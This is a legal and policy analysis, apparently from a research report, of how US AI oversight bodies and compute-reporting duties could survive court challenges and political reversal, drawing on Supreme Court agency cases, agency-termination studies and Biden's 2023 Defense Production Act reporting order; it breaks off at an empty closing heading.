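For ninety years, Congress could protect an agency from presidential control by giving it several commissioners instead of one director. The Supreme Court allowed this in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Slaughter sued, and two lower courts sided with her because the 1935 precedent applied directly.

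The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reversed them by six votes to three and overruled the old case. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, and that officials do not answer to a president who cannot dismiss them. Officials use executive power when they write binding rules, investigate businesses, decide cases inside the agency or sue in the name of the United States. The FTC does all four, and it kept all four powers after the ruling.

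Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of ignoring how divided opinion on dismissal was in the country's early years, and of leaving important questions open. The majority did allow for exceptions, since not every office that Congress creates carries executive power. On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in Trump v. Cook. Ballotpedia reports that the five-to-four decision kept Cook in office while the lawsuit over her dismissal continues.

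Commissioners of an AI regulator modeled on the FTC, with the power to give developers orders, would therefore serve at the president's pleasure. The position of an official like the head of the US center is less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a cabinet secretary. It also lists tools that the ruling left alone, such as requiring Senate consent to appointments or a minimum number of members for an agency to act. These could slow a president who wanted to redirect an agency, though a quorum rule can also leave the agency unable to act.

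### Two challenges that failed

The consumer bureau faced a second legal challenge, over its funding. Most agencies depend on annual votes in Congress, but the bureau draws what it needs from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap. Payday lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that public money can be spent only under an appropriation. In 2022 an appeals court agreed and threw out one of the bureau's lending rules, on reasoning that could have struck down all its other rules. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of money and the purposes it may be used for.

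That standard is easy to meet, which greatly weakens Winfree's objection to the US institute's funding. But the year after the bureau won in court, Congress cut the cap on its budget from 12% to 6.5% of a baseline figure.

In Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research (2025), a conservative advocacy group tried to revive the rule from the poultry case. The commission makes phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in rural areas, schools and poor households. Congress did not fix the amount, and a private company helps to calculate it. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3, reasoning that the statute sets a floor and a ceiling because the money must be enough for the listed purposes and no more, and that the private company only advises. A levy on AI developers to pay for testing could use the same design.

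### When an agency claims too much

The other seven cases were about what the agency had tried to do, not how it was designed. FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. (2000) concerned a 1996 Food and Drug Administration rule that restricted cigarette sales and advertising to young people. The agency had said for decades that it had no power to regulate cigarettes, but then decided that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The words of the 1938 drug statute could plausibly cover nicotine. Five justices still rejected the rule, because the statute, if it applied, would have required the agency to ban cigarettes, which it considered unsafe, and Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The justices added that Congress was unlikely to have settled such an important question so indirectly.

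That last remark grew into the major questions doctrine, although a majority of the Court did not use the name until 2022. After the tobacco ruling, the agency had no authority over cigarettes until Congress granted it in 2009.

### The major questions doctrine, step by step

The most recent major example is the U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Two small businesses sued in one court, and five others and twelve states sued in another. Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning was roughly as follows.

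1. The judge asks whether the words could bear the meaning the government wants. A tariff is arguably a way to regulate imports, so the government has something to work with. In an ordinary case that might be enough to keep the argument going.
2. The judge then looks at the size of the claimed power. On the government's reading, a president could tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time. The government itself forecast that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. The student loan cancellation that the Court blocked in 2023, another major questions case, involved $430 billion.
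3. Next comes history. No president had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years, though presidents had used it often for sanctions and had imposed tariffs under other laws.
4. The judge compares the way Congress normally hands over this kind of power. Tariff statutes use words such as "duty", cap the rate or the duration, and require an investigation first. The 1977 Act has none of these features.
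5. If the power is extraordinary, the government must show clear authorization from Congress. A plausible reading of a vague phrase no longer suffices, and here the government had nothing better.

The government asked for exceptions for emergencies and for foreign affairs, and Roberts refused both. He argued that emergency powers are easy to abuse, and dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. His refusal on foreign affairs was narrower, because it relied on the Constitution giving Congress alone the power to tax imports. The answer might differ where the president has some authority of his own. An AI measure that a president defended as national security would probably raise that question.

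Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the opinion. Justice Elena Kagan, with Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the Act gave the same result. All six agreed that the Act lists nine things a president may do, none of which is taxing, and that the government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. Three justices dissented, so the doctrine did not have a majority in this case, though six justices had applied it to climate policy four years earlier. Conservatives had used it against Biden's environmental policies (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*), so it can now limit a president of either party.

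The president kept a narrower power to impose tariffs. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the ruling affected over $130 billion in tariffs already collected, and that the administration imposed new ones within hours under a different law. That law limits such tariffs to 15% and 150 days.

### Evictions, vaccines and coal

Three earlier cases follow the same reasoning. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned landlords across much of the country from evicting tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic. It relied on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease, which gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, noting its economic effect of nearly $50 billion. Congress has not replaced the ban.

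In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. OSHA's 1970 statute refers to "safe and healthful working conditions". Six justices thought this covered workplace dangers but not Covid-19, which they saw as a danger of life in general. The ruling only suspended the rule while the lawsuit continued, but OSHA withdrew it two weeks later and has not tried again.

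West Virginia v. EPA (2022) concerned a 2015 plan under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have pushed the country's power supply away from coal. The Clean Air Act required the agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction", which until then had nearly always meant cleaner equipment at each plant. The Court held that this phrase did not authorize the agency to restructure the power grid. The agency kept its authority over individual plants and in 2024 issued a narrower rule, which the next administration proposed to repeal in 2025.

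### Losing the benefit of the doubt

In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the benefit of the doubt that judges had given agencies on unclear statutes since 1984. Herring fishing companies had objected to paying up to about $710 a day for government-approved monitors on their boats when the statute did not clearly require them to. The Court held that judges must work out the best reading of a statute themselves, although they may consider the agency's view. It sent the case back without deciding whether the companies had to pay. Older decisions that relied on deference remain good law.

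In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island upheld the monitoring rule without deferring to the fisheries agency. By then the program had been idle for two years because the agency lacked money for its share of the cost.

How much this matters to an AI regulator depends on how Congress writes the statute. Suppose Congress required reports on "frontier models" without defining the phrase. Before 2024, a court would have accepted any reasonable definition from the agency, but now a judge would decide what the phrase means. If the statute told the agency to define the phrase by regulation, however, the judge would check only that the agency had stayed within the limits Congress set and had properly explained its decision. The Court expressly allowed for that kind of instruction.

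SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) limits the fines agencies can impose without going to court. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud and imposed a $300,000 penalty through its own in-house judge. The Supreme Court held that a person accused of fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks such a penalty, because the claim resembles a long-established kind of private lawsuit. The SEC now has to take these cases to federal court, which is slower. The decision left standing a 1977 ruling that lets the government fine employers in-house for breaking workplace safety rules. Failing to file a report on a training run looks more like breaking a safety rule than like fraud, so in-house fines for it might survive, but the boundary is unsettled.

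### Do courts trim or abolish?

In the table, cases from 2022 onward are less than five years old, and the last column gives their position so far.

| Case | Body | Defect | Remedy | Five years later, or so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schechter (1935) | National Recovery Administration | No standards from Congress; reached local trade | Codes void | Agency gone; Congress had passed its own labor laws |
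| Buckley (1976) | Federal Election Commission | Congressional leaders appointed most members | Enforcement powers suspended after a delay | Full powers, with presidential appointees |
| Northern Pipeline (1982) | Bankruptcy courts | Judges without life tenure decided ordinary lawsuits | Whole jurisdiction void after a delay | Working as part of the trial courts |
| Brown & Williamson (2000) | Food and Drug Administration | Statute did not cover tobacco | Rule void | No power over tobacco until 2009 |
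| Free Enterprise Fund (2010) | Audit oversight board | Two layers of protection from dismissal | One layer severed | Same powers |
| Seila Law (2020) | Consumer bureau | Single director with protection from dismissal | Protection severed | Same powers; leaders trying to dismiss most staff |
| Eviction moratorium (2021) | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Power too large for a 1944 law | Ban ended | No replacement |
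| NFIB v. OSHA (2022) | Workplace safety regulator | Power too large for a 1970 law | Rule suspended | Withdrawn |
| West Virginia (2022) | Environmental Protection Agency | Power too large for a vague phrase | Broad reading rejected | Narrower rule in 2024, which the next administration moved to repeal |
| Consumer bureau funding (2024) | Consumer bureau | None | None | Cap on funds nearly halved by Congress |
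| Loper Bright (2024) | Fisheries regulator | Courts had deferred to its reading | Deference ended | Monitoring rule upheld without it |
| Jarkesy (2024) | Securities and Exchange Commission | Fraud penalties without a jury | Such cases go to court | Same powers, slower route |
| Consumers' Research (2025) | Communications regulator | None | None | Fund intact |
| Learning Resources (2026) | The president | Emergency law did not cover tariffs | Tariffs void | Smaller tariffs under another law |
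| Slaughter (2026) | Federal Trade Commission | Commissioners with protection from dismissal | Protection void | Same powers, under presidential control |

The government lost thirteen of the fifteen cases, but the body disappeared after only one of them. Famous cases are not a representative sample, but the difference is still large. Six of the defeats concerned how Congress had structured a body. In four of those, the Court removed or suspended particular features. In the other two it struck down the whole scheme, in the bankruptcy case because Congress had combined lawful and unlawful powers in a single grant. A safety statute would be much less exposed to that risk if it set out each power in its own section and included a severability clause.

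The cases also support the suspicion that new uses of old statutes fare worst. In five of them, on tobacco, evictions, vaccines, coal and tariffs, the government claimed a new and very large power under a law that was at least 45 years old, and it lost all five. But some new uses of old laws have succeeded. In 2007 the Court held that the Clean Air Act of 1970 covers greenhouse gases. On the day it blocked the workplace vaccine rule, it allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health money, under statutes dating from the 1960s. In 2025 it upheld a rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to kits for assembling guns at home.

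The agencies that won in court were doing something close to their usual work. The firearms bureau had always regulated gun sales, and the health department had long attached safety conditions to its payments, but nobody had thought of the disease control agency as a regulator of landlords. The age of a statute therefore matters less than how far the agency has moved from its normal work and how much money is at stake. An order that every developer submit its models for testing, under a general law from 1950, would do badly on both counts. A testing condition in the government's own contracts with AI companies would be much easier to defend.

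The two kinds of defeat also differ in how long the damage lasts. The election commission was back after sixty days and the bankruptcy courts after about eighteen months, because Congress already wanted these bodies and had only to fix their design. The Food and Drug Administration waited nine years for its power over tobacco, and the disease control agency still has no power to stop evictions. Congress had never agreed to those powers, so the agencies' supporters had to win the political argument from the beginning. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the compute in the largest training runs would grow eightfold in eighteen months, about as long as it took to restore the bankruptcy courts.

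## How often do agencies end by political decision instead?

Only one of the bodies in those fifteen Supreme Court cases disappeared. Political scientists who have counted agency closures find that elected officials end agencies far more often than judges do.

### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* made the first count, comparing the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 (about 15%) had gone by 1973, which suggested that agencies rarely end. But *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that Kaufman admitted his sample leaned heavily toward durable bodies. The count missed any agency that opened and closed between the two years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1960.

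Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by tracking 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 year by year. By the end of the study period, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. Over the 6,550 agency-years in the data, just under 4% of agencies ended each year. Many of them ended by merger. The Council on Economic Policy, for instance, opened in 1973 and was absorbed into another White House body a year later, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis did not count a change of name alone as an ending, so the twice-renamed US center would count as having survived.

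Politics explained much of the risk. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president at its founding. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The US center was founded under Joe Biden and a divided Congress, and in January 2025 Donald Trump took office with a Republican Congress. Lewis's two estimates together imply that such a change multiplies the yearly risk by about three. The center survived the change, but the comparison is loose because the study left out research bodies and very small offices.

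Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after its founding. For the US center, that would be November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

Studies disagree on whether agencies created by statute last longer. Kaufman found no difference between agencies that Congress created and those that presidents or departments created. Lewis estimated that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end, after allowing for whether an agency was meant to be temporary. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those created by law had lasted 36.9 years on average, against 22.8 for the rest. The eight that began with an executive or departmental order had lasted an average of 8.5 years.

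Eight is a small number, and some of the gap probably has nothing to do with legal form. Congress tends to pass statutes for bodies that already have broad support, which would have helped them anyway. A 2002 study by William Howell and David Lewis found that agencies presidents created on their own also had fewer protections from presidential control than agencies Congress created. So comparing agencies created by statute with those created by order partly means comparing more protected agencies with less protected ones.

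Agencies can also end without their opponents taking power. Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended, even though Democrats had founded them. Boin and colleagues conclude that the effect of an organization's original design changes as it ages, and that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design.

### How often agencies lose in court

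Agencies often lose in court, but a loss usually overturns one decision and the agency survives. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models, trained on cases that legal experts had labeled, to classify about 500,000 published federal decisions. From 1920 to 2020, the courts of appeals sided with agencies in an average of 58% of disputes over how an agency read a statute, and the Supreme Court did so in 50%. The rates in the courts of appeals barely changed after the Supreme Court adopted Chevron deference in 1984.

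Barnett and Walker read 1,330 appeals court opinions from 2003 to 2013. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they found that agencies won 77.3% of the time when judges applied Chevron deference, 56.0% when judges gave the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and 38.5% when judges decided the question afresh. But judges had some freedom to choose the standard, and they may have chosen deference when they already agreed with the agency.

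The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* found that agencies won 52 (57%) of 91 lower court decisions from the 14 months after Loper Bright ended Chevron deference. The center, which favors stronger regulation, compares this with a win rate of 70% or more under Chevron. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the opposite political side, does not dispute the count but argues that the old rate was the problem, because deference had tempted agencies to go beyond their statutes.

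Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court thought Congress had meant to leave them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the words of the statute clear. This breakdown is more useful to someone drafting an AI law than the overall rate, because a legislature can decide which of these positions its agency will be in.

Win rates also miss changes in how boldly agencies read their statutes, as a model in *Deference Realities* helps to explain. Suppose an agency can choose any reading of its statute from 0 (timid) to 1 (bold), and judges' tolerance for boldness is spread evenly over the same range. A reading of 0.7 then survives 30% of the time. The agency wants a bold reading that also survives, and the best compromise is 0.5, which wins half its cases. If the Supreme Court then tells judges to accept readings up to 0.2 beyond their own limit, an agency that stayed at 0.5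 would win 70% of the time, but an agency that adapts will move to 0.6 and win 60%.

Taking deference away has the reverse effect. The agency retreats to a safer reading of the law, so its win rate falls by only ten points, instead of the twenty it would have lost by keeping its old reading. Court statistics leave out the bolder rules that the agency no longer writes. They also leave out the rules that nobody challenges, although these may be fairly few. A head of the Environmental Protection Agency under Ronald Reagan reported that 80% of the agency's rules over ten years had ended up in litigation.

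Agencies seem to leave a rule alone once it has survived in court. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, who followed regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron between 2004 and 2024. Agencies rarely reversed the interpretation the court had approved. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to protect a safety rule through ordinary rulemaking, but changes of administration in that period were milder than the most recent one.

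### An office with a statute and no money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised it. The office published about 750 studies, including skeptical ones on Reagan's missile defense plans that turned some conservatives against it.

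Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year and had some 140 permanent staff. Its critics thought its reports took too long and duplicated work others could do. In the summer of 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final spending bill funded only its closure. The office shut on September 29.

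The office has now been shut for longer than it was open, but Congress never repealed the 1972 act. The office still legally has a board and a list of duties, and it could reopen if Congress funded it. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the final law left it out.

Defunding an agency is much easier than repealing its statute. Repeal requires both houses to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. But one house can often defund an office by refusing to include its money, since both houses have to agree on an appropriation. In 1995 Congress denied the Bureau of Mines an appropriation, and within three months the bureau was gone and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs, as Boin and colleagues recount. Congress could defund the US center in the same way even if a statute named it.

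### The Corporate Transparency Act

A second law shows how a reporting rule can end while its statute, budget and agency all remain. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021 with bipartisan support, requires companies to tell the Treasury Department who owns or controls them. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network keeps the answers in a database that investigators can use to trace money through shell companies. Compute reporting would likewise have private companies give the government facts about themselves that officials could not easily find out, but the Act's requirement reached far more companies, an estimated 32 million.

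The National Small Business Association, a lobbying group, sued in November 2022, more than a year before the duty took effect. Fortune (2022) reported its arguments that the rule burdened small firms, violated privacy and free speech, and took over the states' power to govern businesses. By spring 2024, 22 states had filed a brief supporting the challenge, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Treasury Department Pushes Back Against State Efforts to Dissolve CTA* (2024). Courts reached conflicting decisions.

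| Date | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Trial court, Alabama | Against the Act: beyond Congress's powers | Protected only the association and its members |
| September and October 2024 | Trial courts, Oregon and Virginia | For the Act: probably constitutional | Duty stayed in force |
| December 2024 | Trial court, Texas (*Texas Top Cop Shop*) | Against | Blocked the duty nationwide |
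| January 2025 | Trial court, Texas (*Smith*) | Against | Second nationwide block |
| January 2025 | Supreme Court | Suspended the first block during the appeal | Second block remained |
| February 2025 | Trial court, Maine | For | Duty survived that challenge |
| February 2025 | Trial court, Texas (*Smith*) | Judge lifted the second block | Duty back in force |
| March 2025 | Trial court, Michigan | Against: an unreasonable search | Protected only the plaintiffs |
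| December 2025 | Appeals court, Atlanta | For: reversed the Alabama ruling | Act constitutional on its face |

The main dispute was over Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The Alabama judge reasoned that the Act applied to companies because they had registered with a state, whether or not they did any business. The appeals court in Atlanta answered that companies exist mainly to do business, and that Congress may regulate anonymous business dealings. It also thought that requiring a short, uniform form was not an unreasonable search. An AI developer that sells to customers in every state would struggle to use the Alabama judge's argument, though it could still raise the privacy and speech objections.

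After the *Smith* judge lifted the block, the Treasury set a new filing deadline of March 21, 2025, as Law360's *Smith et al v. United States Department of The Treasury et al* records. But in early March the department announced that it would not enforce the Act against American companies, and later that month it issued an interim rule exempting them. Foreign companies still had to report, but not on their American owners. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* noted that a foreign company could avoid reporting by moving its American business into a US subsidiary.

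The Treasury did this under a clause of the Act that lets the Treasury Secretary, with the agreement of the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary, exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. The Treasury treated every company formed in the United States as such a class and made the exemption final in August 2026.

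On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over a Treasury rule on company ownership reports. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and that the Treasury plans by February 2027 to delete the data it already holds on them. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) reports that the states call the rule a repeal by rulemaking, while the Treasury says it relieves small businesses.

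Both sides have a serious argument. It would be odd for Congress to build a national database and, in the same law, let one department empty it. But the exemption clause leaves a judgment to the Secretary, and agencies have won nearly all their recent cases under similar wording. The states also have to show that the exemption harms them. If the Treasury deletes the data before a court rules, the states could win and still have to wait for millions of companies to file again.

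The exemption has also kept the courts from settling the constitutional question. In April 2025 the Treasury told the appeals court in New Orleans that its new rule undermined domestic companies' challenges because the duty now covered only foreign firms (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Corporate Transparency Act Rollback Jostles Legal Fights*, 2025). By September 2026 the government was asking the same court to erase the decisions in two cases so the cases could be dismissed (MLex, *US asks appellate courts to vacate Corporate Transparency Act decisions*, 2026).

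Opponents of the Act wanted more than an exemption. Business groups asked the government in May 2026 to support a Supreme Court review, and in June more than two dozen Republican attorneys general filed a brief urging the Court to take up the issue (Bloomberg Law, *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). The opponents had good reason, since a later administration could withdraw the exemption and only a court or Congress could end the duty permanently.

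Judges blocked the reporting duty nationwide for about eleven weeks, while the Treasury has exempted American companies from it for more than twenty months. An agency could also lift a compute reporting duty if the law let it adjust the threshold, as most proposals do so that the law can keep up with the technology. An official who raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^30 operations would exempt every existing model without amending the statute.

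### What a statute leaves to the executive

Officials can sometimes decline to enforce a law without granting an exemption. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's choice to leave a law unenforced, because agencies have limited resources and must set priorities. An announcement like the Treasury's in March 2025 is therefore hard to challenge in court. The policy became easier for the states to challenge once the department wrote it into a rule.

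Political decisions can also cut an agency's staff. Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, and only Congress can abolish it. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced layoffs that, with buyouts, would cut the department from about 4,100 people to about 2,200. Several states, school districts and unions sued. In May a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to take the employees back, finding that it could not carry out its legal duties without them. On July 14 the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend that order, without giving reasons, so the layoffs could go ahead while the lawsuit continued. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president cannot repeal statutes by firing the people needed to carry them out.

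The suspension was temporary and did not establish that the layoffs were lawful. But for a technical body, a temporary ruling may decide the outcome, because an engineer who loses a government job testing AI models can find another job within weeks, and a court victory two years later would not bring back the team.

Political decisions can also let funding expire. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the funds would expire before Congress had to respond. A judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but four days before the deadline the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion of it. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* lists a suit that a group of attorneys general filed on September 30, 2026, over another $810 million that Congress had appropriated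 and the administration was withholding.

A statute still gives an institution's defenders a legal claim they can take to court. The states can argue that the Treasury has disobeyed the Corporate Transparency Act, and Education Department employees can point to duties that Congress imposed. Supporters of the 2023 order on AI had no such claim when Trump revoked it.

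## Can the US government make developers report their compute?

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 is the only federal measure that has made AI developers report large training runs, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start collecting the reports.

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's name for a general-purpose model that could seriously endanger national security or public health and safety. These companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, how they protected that work from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights. They also had to report the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to misuse or break a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. The order did not require companies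 to run such tests.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters counted. Until it did, the order set temporary thresholds.

| What had to be reported | Temporary threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Above any model publicly known at the time |
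| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | A thousandth of the general threshold |
| Computing cluster | Machines in one data center, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, with a peak of 10^20 operations a second | Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips |

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

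### One training run against the threshold

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters (also called weights), and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total is therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

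The run used 38% of the compute in the order's threshold, so Meta would not have had to report it as a general model, although it was nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the order's threshold.

Counting from the hardware gives a different answer. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed those hours would total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The chips actually ran at about a third of their peak speed, partly because they spend time moving data and waiting for each other. The order's wording fits the lower figure better, but the order prescribed no counting method, so a developer near the threshold would have had some room to choose.

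### The proposed rule of September 2024

*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that companies would soon start sending their test results to the government. Commerce first collected information through a pilot survey, then proposed a permanent rule in September.

The proposal would have replaced occasional requests with quarterly reports, in which a company would have said whether it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The threshold for general models stayed at 10^26 operations. For clusters, the department kept the computing threshold but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies were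 above the thresholds.

### A statute from the Korean War

The order rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. The original act had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including those that let the president requisition property and set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Titles I, III and VII remain.

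Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that can force a company to act. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, make the company accept such orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities (U.S. Congress, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 1950). Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government routinely uses the power to prioritize orders. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

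Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, pay subsidies and otherwise help companies expand production needed for defense. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the powers to block foreign takeovers of American firms and to gather information.

Title VII suited Biden's purpose because he wanted information from developers and was not ordering anything from them or paying them to expand. It lets the president require reports from "any person" when the reports are necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

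Title I could be used to demand much more than reporting. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. Forcing Anthropic to drop those terms or retrain its model would have been a far heavier demand than Biden's reporting requirement, which Republicans had already called overreach.

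### Did the Act cover AI reports?

Opponents attacked the legal basis early. Twenty Republican state attorneys general told the Commerce Department that Congress had not authorized the reporting requirement, and in March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Mehra (2025), then a law student at Yale, made the most detailed version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University.

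Mehra's argument depends on the phrase about administering the Act. The Act exists to ensure the country has the goods its defense requires, so a president may only collect information that serves this purpose. AI was not scarce. Mehra puts the industry's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion. Earlier presidents had used the Act for minerals, weapons parts and ventilators, typically in response to a shortage or crisis, whereas Biden was worried about harms that had not happened yet. Mehra also suspects that officials wanted the reports mainly to help design future regulation. Biden justified the order partly by citing fraud, bias and lost jobs, which Mehra notes have little to do with defense.

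The last objection is weaker than it looks, because those passages come from the order's general statements of policy. Section 4.2 has its own justification, evidently written to satisfy the Act, which is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The objection about crises is also hard to reconcile with the Act, in which Congress told defense agencies to assess industry continuously, in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

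Supporters could also point out that Commerce has used Title VII for decades to survey industries that matter to defense, and that the Act makes it a crime to willfully refuse to respond. The surveys continue under Trump. Newsroom America lists one from November 2026, in which Commerce and the Pentagon planned to ask about 500 manufacturers what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. The 2024 proposal would have added AI to the department's existing survey regulations. Officials reasoned that defense contractors were building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could make such models and whether the models were reliable.

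The order differed from a typical survey, which asks many firms about supplies, workers and equipment, and then ends. It required a few firms to keep reporting, with no end date, on matters that included the safety of their products. The requirement to report the location and size of computing clusters was easier to defend, because those facts bear directly on industrial capacity. Red-team results are harder to describe that way, and a judge might have struck out that item and kept the rest.

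Supporters' other main argument was that a duty to inform is milder than a duty to act. A company that had filed its report could still train and sell whatever it liked, and the information power would not have let officials delay a release. The argument seems right, and it also affects how the major questions doctrine would apply.

### Was it a major question?

The two sides would judge the significance of the reporting duty differently. Supporters saw it as paperwork for at most 15 companies, a far smaller burden than the trillions of dollars at stake in the tariff case of February 2026. Mehra expects a heavier burden, including delayed products, and also treats political interest in AI as evidence of significance. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, and Congress had more than 120.

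The opponents' best argument is probably about what else the government's reading would allow a president to do, rather than about compliance costs. The justices considered the same kind of question in the tariff case. If doubts about a product's reliability are enough to bring it under the Act, a president could demand quarterly safety reports from makers of cars, medicines or accounting software. The government would have needed a narrower theory, perhaps one covering only products that the military or critical infrastructure depends on.

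The history gives each side a little support, since the surveys are an old practice but regular safety reports on a new technology were a recent one. The text clearly favors the government. Title VII expressly lets the president "require such reports", while the emergency law behind the tariffs never mentioned tariffs. Even a court that took the doctrine seriously could have found Title VII's wording clear enough for a modest reporting duty.

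An ordinary reading of the statute was probably the bigger threat. Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and a judge might have agreed with Mehra that test results have nothing to do with administering a law about production. But the Act leaves it to the president's "discretion" what information is needed, and agencies have usually won recent cases over similar wording.

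Even if the government had lost in court, a better-drafted order could have met many of the objections. Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order were tied to specific foreign threats and concrete defense needs. Mehra expected courts to defer to such an order because presidents have their own constitutional powers over foreign affairs, though the tariff ruling a year later makes that deference a little less certain.

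### How the duty ended

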